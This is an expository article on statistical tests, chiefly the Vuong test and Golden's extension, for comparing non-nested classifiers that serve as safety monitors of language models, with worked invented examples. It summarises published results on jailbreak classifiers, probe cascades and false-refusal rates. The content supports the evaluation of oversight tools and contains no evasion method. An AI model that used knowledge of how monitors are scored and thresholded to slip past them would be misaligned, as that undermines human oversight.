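# Statistical tests for comparing non-nested classifiers used as safety monitors

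## Safety monitors and the basic terms of comparison

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores each input or output of an AI system for safety risk and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Companies run monitors alongside large language models. An alarm may block a reply, stop an automated task or prompt a human review.

Developers usually have to choose among several candidate monitors, which often have little in common except the task. One may be a short list of weights applied to the monitored model's internal state, and another may be a separate language model that receives only the text. Statisticians call two models non-nested when, roughly, neither is a special case of the other. The Vuong test, introduced by the econometrician Quang Vuong in the late 1980s, is a well-known way to compare such models even when both are wrong. Nobody appears to have published an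 application of it to safety monitors, so working out what it would establish there requires combining the statistical theory with what researchers have measured about monitors.

### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor compares a number from a model with a threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that such a monitor was competitive with more advanced ones, both on mathematical reasoning and on red-teaming data (prompts that testers write to provoke bad behaviour). Monitors differ mainly in where the number comes from.

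An activation probe computes its score from inside the monitored model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Since every token has its own activations, the probe also needs a rule for combining tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and several weighted averages, and got the best results from designs that use every token. The model already computes its activations when it answers, so a probe adds almost no computation, but it does require access to the model's internals.

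A text classifier works from the text alone. To build a fine-tuned one, developers take a pretrained language model, replace the final layer (which normally predicts the next token) with one that outputs a class, and train the result on labelled examples. A prompted language model doesn't need this training. The developer puts the exchange into a prompt and asks for a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues turned the verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two possible continuations, one for each answer. Other developers use only the verdict, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does, so they have no score and no threshold to adjust.

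Developers also chain monitors, so that one requiring little compute scores every case and one requiring more compute scores only the doubtful cases. Definitions of a doubtful case vary. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treated everything below a low threshold as harmless and passed on the rest in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). McKenzie and colleagues passed on the cases whose probe scores were nearest the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores.

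### Why developers compare them

The obvious reason to screen traffic with a probe first is computing cost. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of text classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But those classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and increased Claude's refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. In the successor system, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. This system adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use.

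The study by Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came between the two systems and is a good example of how developers compare monitors. The monitors had to flag harmful prompts before the model replied. The team trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to extract information about biological weapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 2,500 of these came from human attackers, and the rest were dangerous questions from a fixed set, disguised in various ways. Many of the harmless test prompts only looked dangerous.

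The baselines were separate fine-tuned classifiers of several sizes, which took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest model. The best probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. One of these probes, which took about 0.1%, scores each token, keeps a running average so that a long prompt does not dilute a short dangerous passage, and takes the highest value the average reaches. A copy of the largest model with only its last layer retrained took about 4.25% and roughly matched the 25% classifier. (The 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.) A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, so the label "probe" is little guide to quality.

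Chaining two monitors did better still. Putting a good, low-compute first stage in front of the most compute-intensive classifier cut total compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance, and at some settings the chain slightly outperformed that classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the first stage screens out many prompts on which the second would have raised a false alarm.

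The team averaged the trained classifiers over three orderings of the training data but did not test the ranking of the monitors for statistical significance. The roughly 4,000 disguised prompts also carry less information than their number suggests, since many are variants of the same question. The human attackers had been working against other systems, so it is unknown how well the probes would handle attacks aimed at them. But when one monitor costs a twentieth as much as another and performs at least as well, few developers would need a significance test to choose it. The choice is harder when the differences are smaller or the cheaper monitor performs worse. McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors that look for "high-stakes" exchanges, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, rather than unsafe outputs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these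 exchanges and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, but the probe needed only about a millionth of the computation.

### Measures of a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, and raises an alarm on 80 of the unsafe outputs and 45 of the safe ones. (All figures in this subsection without a source are made up.) The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise no alarm, here 20/100 = 20%. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, 45/900 = 5%.

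Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it can only reduce misses and add false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes and text classifiers on the same responses, with each threshold set to give 5% false alarms on a separate calibration set. On the test set, one probe detected 98.6% of harmful responses with a false-alarm rate of 19.0%, while Qwen3Guard, an openly available text classifier, detected 96.8% with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The probe's slightly higher detection rate therefore does not show that it is the better monitor.

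The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, which is 100/1,000 = 10% in the made-up sample. It is not used to calculate the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, but it affects the share of alarms that are correct. In the sample, 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, or 64%. If the same monitor, with the same two rates, ran on a million outputs of which only 100 were unsafe, it would still catch 80 of them but would also raise about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than two alarms in a thousand would be correct. Real traffic is probably much closer to the second example. Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of traffic.

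To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe cases score 0.4 and 0.1, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scoring every unsafe case above every safe one gives 1.

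The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that operators deploy a score with a threshold, not an AUROC. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues used a variant that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates more weight.

Log loss treats the score as a probability. For one case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the monitor assigned to the true label. If a monitor assigns a probability of 0.8 to an output being unsafe, its loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the output is unsafe and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is safe. Lower is better, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.99 for a safe output would give a loss of 4.61. Developers commonly train probes by minimising log loss, which is also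 called cross-entropy.

Log loss and AUROC can disagree. Dividing all of a monitor's probabilities by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but sharply raises the log loss on unsafe cases. A real disagreement of this sort appears in the experiments of Cunningham and colleagues. Their partly retrained models did as well on the final test as some fully trained classifiers, but had much higher losses on data like the training data, similar to those of far smaller and far worse models. The two comparisons used different measures and different data, so one cannot tell how much each contributed to the disagreement. Still, choosing a monitor by its loss on familiar data would have ruled out one of the best candidates.

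### Testing a difference

Two monitors almost always perform somewhat differently on a sample of labelled cases. A statistical test is used to judge whether chance in the choice of cases could easily have produced the difference. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no real difference. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is often mistaken for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

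In a hypothetical example, a developer tests an old and a new version of a monitor on the same 100 unsafe outputs. The old version catches 75 and the new one catches 85. They catch 70 outputs in common and both miss another 10, so they disagree on 20, and the new version is right on 15 of those. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.041, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

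This is a paired comparison because both monitors classify the same cases and the test uses the difference between them on each case. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some outputs being easy for any monitor and others being hard for all of them. If the developer had tested the two versions on separate sets of 100 outputs and found the same 75 and 85, a standard test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. The coin-toss argument holds only if the 20 disagreements are independent. If 15 of them were rewordings of a single request, those 15 together would provide little more evidence than one toss.

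Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Suppose the new version would win three quarters of all disagreements in the long run, a large advantage. The test would then give a p-value below 0.05 only about 62% of the time with 20 disagreements, and about 90% of the time with 40. A result that is not significant may therefore mean only that the sample was small. For Anthropic's first classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38% rise in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations if the figure is in percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page describes the refusal rate as not statistically significantly higher. This is a fair description of the test result, but the true increase need not be zero, and at the measured rate a million conversations would contain 3,800 additional refusals.

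### Two invented monitors

In this invented example, monitor A is an activation probe and monitor B is a text classifier. Both were trained beforehand on other data. Each estimates the probability that an output is unsafe, and both score the same 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 100 are unsafe.

The loss difference for each output is B's log loss minus A's, so a positive difference means that A did better on that output.

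| Outputs | Number | Mean loss difference (B minus A) | Contribution to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 900 | +0.04 | 0.9 × 0.04 = +0.036 |
| Unsafe | 100 | −0.16 | 0.1 × (−0.16) = −0.016 |
| All | 1,000 | +0.02 | +0.020 |

The loss difference over all 1,000 outputs has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It therefore varies widely from one output to the next, and B has the lower loss on many of them.

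Because the losses are logarithms, differences between their means translate into probability ratios. On a typical safe output, A assigns the correct label about 1.04 times the probability that B does. On a typical unsafe output, B assigns the correct label about 1.17 times the probability that A does. A does better overall because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones nine to one. But a safety monitor is meant to catch unsafe outputs, and the table doesn't include either monitor's miss rate at any threshold. Even if a test found the overall difference of +0.02 statistically significant, it would still be unclear in what sense A is better.

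## What "non-nested" and "misspecified" mean for monitors

In the Vuong test, the better of two models is the one closer to the process that generated the data. Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) covers nested, overlapping and non-nested models, whether both, one or neither is misspecified. These terms describe sets of probability rules. A monitor in use is a single rule, so we have to decide which set each monitor comes from before applying the terms to it.

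### Model families

A model family is the set of all probability rules obtained by varying a model's free parameters. *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000) likewise defines a probability model as a set of distributions. For monitors, a rule assigns each text a probability of being unsafe. A logistic probe, for example, computes the weighted sum z = w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. It then converts z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each choice of w and b gives one rule in the family. Training selects one of these rules, and a frozen monitor is that rule with its parameters fixed.

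Two families are nested if one contains every rule in the other. They are strictly non-nested if they have no rule in common, and overlapping if they share some rules but each has rules the other lacks. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) explains that overlapping models make identical predictions in some populations, while strictly non-nested models never do.

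Shared rules are easy to overlook. The same paper's example of a strictly non-nested pair is a logistic model and a "normal ogive" model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. But if the slopes in both models may be zero, the families overlap, because both can reduce to constant probabilities. Golden simulates a pair of logistic models, one with only a slope and the other with only a constant. Neither contains the other, but both contain the rule that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything.

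The Vuong statistic behaves differently when the same rule is closest to the truth in both families. *Model selection tests for truncated vine copulas under nested hypotheses* (2025) notes that this cannot happen with strictly non-nested families, which have no rule in common. With overlapping families, whether it happens depends on the data.

### How monitors are related

A logistic probe that uses 100 of a layer's activations is nested in the probe that uses all of them, because setting the other weights to zero turns the larger probe into the smaller one.

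The mean-pooled linear probe is nested in the attention probe, even though the two combine tokens differently. The mean-pooled probe computes w·x for each of n tokens and averages the results, so each token gets a weight of 1/n. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In its simplest form, it has a second list of numbers, the query q, and gives each token a weight proportional to e^(q·x). If every entry of q is zero, every weight is proportional to e⁰ = 1, so the weights are again 1/n and the attention probe becomes the mean-pooled probe.

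Kramár and colleagues use a more elaborate attention probe, which first passes the activations through a small neural network that replaces negative intermediate values with zero. The mean-pooled probe is still nested in it if each hidden layer has at least two units. One unit can carry w·x when it is positive, the other can carry −w·x when that is positive, and subtracting the second from the first at the end recovers w·x.

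A probe that takes the highest token score rather than the mean has as many parameters as the mean-pooled probe. The two agree on one-token texts, but on longer texts neither can generally reproduce the other. They overlap, because they agree on every text when the weights are all zero.

Two logistic probes on different layers of the same model have overlapping families, not strictly non-nested ones, even though the probes take different inputs. Setting a probe's weights to zero leaves only b, and varying b produces every constant probability between 0 and 1, so both families contain all of these constant rules. A fine-tuned text classifier also gives every text the same probability when the weights of its last layer are zero, so a small probe and a large text classifier usually have overlapping families too. Constant rules are useless as monitors, but they can still be the closest to the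 truth. If neither layer carried any information about safety, the best rule in both probe families would be the constant equal to the base rate.

A prompted language model with a fixed prompt has no free parameters, so its family is a single rule. That rule either belongs to the other family or doesn't, so the two families can't partly overlap. It is very unlikely that any choice of weights would make a probe reproduce a prompted model's probabilities on every text, so this pair is strictly non-nested. This changes if the developer adjusts anything. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts before keeping their original one, and a choice among nine prompts is a family of nine rules. Developers may also rescale a raw score by fitting a slope and a constant to labelled data, which gives a family with two free parameters. Setting the slope to zero again produces the constant rules.

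A prompted model that returns only a verdict does not give probabilities, so the evaluator has to assign one to each verdict before using log loss to compare the model with a probe. These probabilities must be strictly between 0 and 1, because if "unsafe" is read as 1 and "safe" as 0, a single mistake makes the log loss infinite.

For more complicated models, it can be hard to tell whether they are nested, overlapping or strictly non-nested. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) reports this difficulty for models built from differential equations, and the task is surely no easier for two fine-tuned language models with different architectures, because nobody can list the rules that each could produce. But both can usually produce rules that give the same output for every input, so it is safer to assume that they overlap than that they are strictly non-nested.

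### Activations as a function of the text

A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed calculation. Anyone with the text and the model's weights could repeat it, so any rule based on the activations is indirectly a rule based on the text. Gao states the consequence as a formal proposition that, given the full text, the activations add no information about the label, and the best possible rule based on the text is at least as good as the best one based on the activations. This can make every probe seem nested in every text classifier.

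The proposition is correct for a reader who can apply any rule to the text. A real text classifier has a fixed architecture and a limited number of parameters, so its family contains only the rules that these can produce. To reproduce a probe's rule, it would have to work out the relevant activations of another model from the text alone. An exact copy of the monitored model with an output attached at the probe's layer could do this, so its family would contain the probe's. A separate classifier a hundredth of the size generally could not. Similarly, 8,633 determines its prime factors, but someone who is told that they are 89 and 97 has an advantage over someone who has to find them.

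The best probes in Kramár and colleagues' study detected requests for help with cyberattacks better than a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the text, and about as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could draw on computation by a more capable model than Flash Lite. According to Gao, such a result shows that a probe of this kind predicts better than a particular text-based competitor, but it is not evidence that the activations reveal a hidden intent or any other information missing from the text.

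When the text classifier doesn't receive everything that went into the activations, the probe may have information that no text classifier could recover from the same text, however large it was. For example, the monitored model might process an operator's confidential instructions, a long conversation and its own reply, while the text classifier receives only the reply. Gao asks anyone making a claim about the probe to state such an omission. For the Vuong test, both families must also describe the probability of the label given the same observed variables. The simplest way to arrange this is to count everything that either monitor receives as the input, and to treat the text classifier as a rule that ignores part of it.

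### Misspecification and closeness to the truth

A family is misspecified if it does not contain the true distribution of the data. For monitors, the true distribution gives the actual probability, for each input, that the labeling procedure used will label it "unsafe".

A monitor's family is almost certain to be misspecified. If a written policy settles the label of every text, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a logistic probe can't produce either value with finite weights. If reviewers sometimes disagree, the true probabilities can lie in between, but a logistic probe would be correct only if a single weighted sum of activations gave exactly the right probability for every possible text. Developers have no reason to expect this of a few thousand learned weights. It would also require the probabilities to be right within every group of texts, so that among French texts given a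 probability of 0.2, for example, exactly 20% would be unsafe in the long run, and the same would hold among short texts.

If all the candidates are wrong, comparing them requires a measure of how wrong each one is. Vuong uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a label with two possible values, if the true probability of "unsafe" is p and the monitor gives q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

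The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Suppose a type of output is unsafe 30% of the time, and two hypothetical monitors put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.2 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.028 for the first monitor and 0.082 for the second, so the first is closer to the truth.

Log loss gives the same ranking, for a simple reason. The first monitor's expected log loss is −0.3 ln 0.2 − 0.7 ln 0.8 = 0.639, and the second's is 0.693. Even a monitor that gave the true probability of 0.3 would have an expected loss of 0.611, because nobody can predict the individual labels with certainty. Subtracting this unavoidable loss from 0.639 and 0.693 leaves 0.028 and 0.082, the two divergences. In general,

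expected log loss = unavoidable loss + Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The unavoidable loss depends only on the true distribution, so whatever minimises expected log loss also minimises the divergence. For a population of texts, one averages both over the texts. A developer normally doesn't know the unavoidable loss, and so can't tell how far either monitor is from the truth. But the unavoidable loss cancels when one monitor's loss is subtracted from the other's, so the mean loss difference of +0.02 between the invented monitors A and B in the previous section estimates how much closer A is to the truth.

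The best approximation is the member of a family with the smallest expected loss on the true distribution, but it can still describe that distribution poorly. Suppose a monitor uses one feature, the amount of technical vocabulary in an output, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Outputs with none are unsafe 10% of the time, those with some 60%, and those with a lot 20% (perhaps because most of these are textbook passages). Under a logistic rule, the predicted probability can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as the vocabulary increases. The best approximation predicts about 25%, 30% and 35%, so it gives the highest probability to outputs with a lot of technical vocabulary, although those with some are unsafe most often. Its average divergence from the truth is 0.107, hardly better than the 0.111 of a rule that predicts 30% for every output. More data would not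 help, because no other rule in the family has a smaller divergence.

Training also may not find the best approximation. When Kramár and colleagues trained their probes, the results varied a lot with the random starting values, especially for non-linear probes, so the team trained many and kept the best. They also changed some probes after training. For their version of the running-average probe, they fitted the weights with a plain mean over tokens and introduced the running average only when using the probe. Weights chosen for one family may not be the best ones for another. A best approximation may also not exist. If some weighted sum separates all the unsafe texts from the safe ones, making the weights larger always lowers the loss, so no finite choice is best. Classical theory, as Golden sets it out, assumes a unique best choice of parameters.

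### Tests of truth and tests of closeness

The classical way to compare two fitted models is the likelihood-ratio test, whose theory Samuel Wilks supplied in 1938. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the true labels, which equals minus its total log loss. Suppose that adding two activations to a probe and refitting it lowers its total loss on the training data by 4. Wilks's statistic is twice this drop, or 8. If the two activations were useless, then in large samples the statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter, and would reach 8 only about 1.8% of the time.

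A correction like this is necessary because the larger of two nested families always fits the data at least as well as the smaller. Golden simulated 100 samples each of 10, 100 and 1,000 cases, from a process in which the extra feature was irrelevant. Choosing the model with the higher likelihood selected the larger family in 97, 90 and 78 of the samples, respectively. The rest were ties because of rounding. Wilks's test selected the larger family in only 7, 4 and 4.

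*On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) notes that the likelihood-ratio statistic no longer follows a chi-square distribution when the models are not nested, as with a probe and a text classifier. In the invented example, probe A's total log loss on 1,000 outputs was 20 lower than text classifier B's. Text classifiers usually have far more parameters than probes, so B would be treated as the larger model. That gives a statistic of −40, but a chi-square variable can't be negative. The example also breaks another of the test's assumptions, because the developer did not fit the two monitors to the data used to compare them.

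Wilks's result also requires the larger family to contain the true distribution. Vuong showed that when it doesn't, the likelihood-ratio statistic for nested models is generally distributed as a weighted sum of chi-square variables, so the usual critical values are wrong. A developer who fitted a mean-pooled probe and an attention probe to the same data therefore couldn't rely on the textbook test, even though the first is a special case of the second.

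In the early 1960s, well before Vuong, David Cox proposed a test for non-nested models. Unlike Vuong's test, it checks whether a given model is true, using a rival model as evidence. It compares the observed difference in the two models' log-likelihoods with the difference expected if the given model were true, and rejects that model if the observed and expected differences are too far apart. One then repeats the test with the models' roles swapped, so it may reject both models or neither.

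The J test, which Russell Davidson and James MacKinnon introduced for regression models in 1981, has the same aim. It adds the rival model's fitted predictions to the given model as an extra variable and tests whether that variable's coefficient is zero. With monitors, a developer could refit a probe with the text classifier's score as an extra feature. If the probe's family contained the true model, the score would add no predictive information. A coefficient clearly different from zero would be evidence that the probe's family is misspecified, and would suggest that the two monitors together can predict better than the probe alone.

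Tojeiro, Cribari-Neto and colleagues (2026), in *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models*, start from the same case-by-case differences in log-likelihood as Vuong but test a different null hypothesis. Vuong's is that the average difference is zero, meaning that the two models are equally close to the truth. Theirs is that a particular model is true, so they subtract the average difference expected if it were, which they estimate by simulation. They also have a combined test of whether any of the candidates is true. In one setting where neither of two candidates could describe the process that generated the data, this test rejected both in 49.8% of samples of 100 cases and 95.4% of samples of 500.

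A test of truth has a drawback as a way to choose a monitor, because the developer already knows that both families are almost certainly misspecified, and a large enough sample will usually confirm it. In the earlier example, outputs are unsafe 30% of the time, and two fixed rules give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.415. With enough data, a test of truth would reject both rules. Yet their divergences from the truth are almost exactly equal, at 0.028, so they perform almost equally well on log loss. Vuong's null hypothesis describes this situation. However, his test can't detect that both monitors are bad, since one may be significantly closer to the truth than the other and still be too far from it to use.

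## The Vuong test and its extension to other losses

Vuong's test takes the difference between two models' log losses on every labelled case, averages the differences, and compares the average with its standard error. The null hypothesis concerns the best approximations in the two families, but a developer sees only the fitted rules. H. Linhart had published a test of the same form in 1988 for strictly non-nested families. According to Golden, Vuong essentially combined it with the likelihood-ratio test to get a procedure that works however the two families are related.

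### The steps of the test

Suppose a developer has n labelled outputs and two families of classifiers, F and G.

1. Fit each family to the n outputs by choosing the parameters that give the lowest total log loss (maximum-likelihood estimation).
2. On each output, subtract the log loss of F's fitted rule from that of G's. A positive difference favours F.
3. Average the n differences.
4. Divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error of the average.
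5. Divide the average by its standard error. The result, z, approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true, so it should lie beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

In an invented example, family F uses only whether an output names a dangerous chemical, and family G uses only whether it contains step-by-step instructions. Each family has two free parameters, the probability of "unsafe" when its feature is present and the probability when it is absent. The developer has 400 labelled outputs. Of these, 100 name a chemical, and 60 of them are unsafe, compared with 30 of the other 300. Instructions appear in 200 outputs, and 70 of them are unsafe, compared with 20 of the other 200. In families this simple, the observed shares of unsafe outputs give the lowest log loss, so the fitted probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1 for F, and 0.35 and 0.1 for G.

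| Names a chemical | Has instructions | Label | Outputs | Loss difference (G minus F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unsafe | 50 | +0.54 |
| Yes | No | Unsafe | 10 | +1.79 |
| No | Yes | Unsafe | 20 | −1.25 |
| No | No | Unsafe | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Safe | 20 | −0.49 |
| Yes | No | Safe | 20 | −0.81 |
| No | Yes | Safe | 110 | +0.33 |
| No | No | Safe | 160 | 0 |

For the 50 outputs in the top row, F's rule gave the true label a probability of 0.6 and G's gave it 0.35, so the difference is ln(0.6/0.35) = 0.54. The 170 outputs with neither feature contribute nothing, because both rules give them the same probability. Over all 400 outputs the average difference is 0.074 and the standard deviation is 0.513. The standard error is 0.513/√400 = 0.0257, so z = 2.89. A normal variable lies that far from zero, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time. (Since F and G both contain the constant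 rules, Vuong's full procedure would begin by checking that their best approximations differ, which the next section explains.)

Both models have to score the same outputs against the same labels. The RDocumentation page for one implementation warns users to keep the cases in the same order for both models, since the software doesn't check this. A mismatch would be easy to miss because the average difference in loss would stay the same, but the standard deviation of the differences would be wrong, and so would z.

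### The null hypothesis and the three verdicts

The null hypothesis is that the two best approximations have equal expected loss:

E[log loss of F's best approximation] = E[log loss of G's best approximation].

The expectation is over the distribution that supplied the cases. Equal expected log loss means the two families come equally close to the truth. In the example, F's best approximation uses the true share of unsafe outputs among all outputs that name a chemical. The observed 60% is an estimate of that share.

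With the usual threshold, the test has three possible verdicts. If z is above 1.96, the evidence favours F, and if it is below −1.96, the evidence favours G. In between, there is not enough evidence to choose, which, as with any test, may mean only that the sample was small. Golden contrasts this three-way outcome with model selection criteria, which pick the model with the lowest estimated loss, however small the difference.

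The test concerns best approximations, but it can use fitted rules without allowing for the fitting because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the parameters raises it very little. Suppose the true share among outputs naming a chemical is 0.6. A share estimated from 100 outputs is typically off by about 0.05, and using 0.65 instead of 0.6 raises the expected loss on such outputs by only 0.005. Averaged over all outputs, the increase is about 0.001, compared with a standard error of 0.026. With four times as much data, the typical error in the share would halve and the resulting increase in expected loss would fall to a quarter, while the standard error would only halve. So as the sample grows, the effect of fitting becomes negligible compared with the effect of chance in which cases are sampled.

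This argument requires many cases per parameter, which a monitor's training data often lacks. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually separate 1,000 training outputs perfectly, whatever their labels, so comparing its near-zero training loss with another model's would not show which family is closer to the truth. A developer who followed Vuong's original procedure, fitting and testing on the same 1,000 outputs, would get a very large z in favour of the probe even if its activations contained no information about safety.

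### Corrections for the number of parameters

For models with far fewer parameters than cases, statisticians often correct the average difference for the number of parameters. Under the classical conditions, adding a useless parameter and refitting lowers the total training loss by 0.5 on average, which gives the larger model an unfair advantage. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 1 to a model's total loss, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds half the natural logarithm of the number of cases, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 cases.

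The R function documented in Jackman's *vuong function* prints the uncorrected statistic and the two corrected ones, and Jackman acknowledges that the corrections sometimes lead to conflicting conclusions. Conflicts are easy to construct, for example with two fitted models whose losses differ by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, where the leading model has ten more parameters.

| Cases | z, no correction | z, AIC correction | z, BIC correction |
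|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.53 | 1.26 | −1.84 |
| 100,000 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.6 |

With 1,000 cases, the larger model is significantly ahead without a correction, insignificantly ahead under AIC, and behind under BIC. With 100,000 cases, the choice of correction hardly matters. The total AIC correction stays at 10 as the sample grows, so the correction per case shrinks like 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only like 1/√n. BIC's correction per case shrinks more slowly than AIC's because its total grows with log n. At 100,000 cases it still lowers z by 0.7, which could decide a close comparison.

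These corrections cancel if the two models have the same number of parameters, as F and G do. They also don't apply to a monitor trained on other data and then frozen, because the developer didn't fit any of its parameters to the test cases.

### The result for monitors A and B

The invented monitors A (an activation probe) and B (a text classifier) are frozen in this way, so the calculation treats both as fixed rules and starts at the second step. Over 1,000 outputs, the loss difference, B minus A, had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Therefore

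z = 0.02 × √1,000 / 0.25 = 2.53,

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.011, in favour of A.

If A and B had the same expected log loss on the distribution these outputs came from, and the outputs were independent, a random sample of 1,000 would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that A's expected log loss is lower on that distribution. It does not mean that A has a 98.9% chance of being better, and it is not direct evidence about either monitor's miss rate.

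A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. The standard error is 0.25/√1,000 = 0.0079, so the 95% interval for the expected difference runs from about 0.005 to 0.035. A's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the observed one to nearly twice as large. Merkle, You and Preacher (2016) similarly use Vuong's theory to put confidence intervals around differences in BIC between non-nested models.

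The sample was also a little small. If the true difference were exactly 0.02, with the same standard deviation, a test on 1,000 outputs would give a significant result in A's favour about 72% of the time, so another developer with an equally good sample could easily have ended up with "not enough evidence". Reaching 90% would take about 1,640 outputs.

Under log loss, a single confident mistake can also make a significant result insignificant. Suppose the developer labels one more output, and A gives its true label a probability of 0.0001 while B gives it a probability close to 1. The loss difference on this output is −9.2. Adding it to the other 1,000 roughly halves the mean, raises the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.38 and lowers z from 2.53 to 0.89. This sensitivity is arguably appropriate, since log loss is meant to punish such mistakes, but it also means that the normal approximation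 can be poor when rare, very large losses matter and the sample contains only one or two of them, or none. Golden warns that the test's behaviour in small samples is likely to vary a lot between applications, and recommends checking it against a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many samples drawn at random from the original data.

The p-value of 0.011 assumes that the developer compared only these two monitors. The test compares one pair at a time, and as Golden notes, running it on many pairs inflates the overall error rate. Five candidate monitors make ten pairs, so if all five were equally good, ten tests at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.5 false positives. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons the threshold would be 0.005, and the result for A and B would no longer be significant.

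### Golden's extension to other losses

Vuong's theory is for log loss, but the argument about the flat minimum doesn't depend on the logarithm. In 2000, Golden described a version for a broad class of losses, which he called the Discrepancy Risk Model Selection Test. The null hypothesis is still that the smallest expected loss in F equals the smallest in G, but with the chosen loss in place of log loss. The steps are also the same, except that the developer uses the chosen loss both to fit the families and to compare them.

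One natural choice is squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Squared error can't exceed 1. A probability of 0.99 for a safe output gives a loss of 0.98, compared with 4.61 under log loss, so one confident mistake has much less influence on the result. Another choice is to weight the log loss by the importance of the case. If each unsafe output counts nine times as much as a safe one, the two classes have equal total weight in the sample of 1,000. The average weighted difference between A and B is then 0.036 − 9 × 0.016 = −0.108, which favors B. Whether that lead is significant depends on its standard error, which the summary figures for A and B don't provide. The choice of loss determines what "better" means, so the developer should make it before looking at the results.

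Golden (2003), in *Discrepancy Risk Model Selection Test Theory for Comparing Possibly Misspecified or Nonnested*, extended the test to observations that depend on each other over time. The data must be stationary, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't change over time, and observations more than some finite number of steps, τ, apart must be independent. If nearby loss differences tend to be similar, each new case adds less information, so the standard error must be larger. The variance of the average difference is then about 1 + 2τr times what it would be with independent cases, where r is the average correlation between differences up to τ steps apart.

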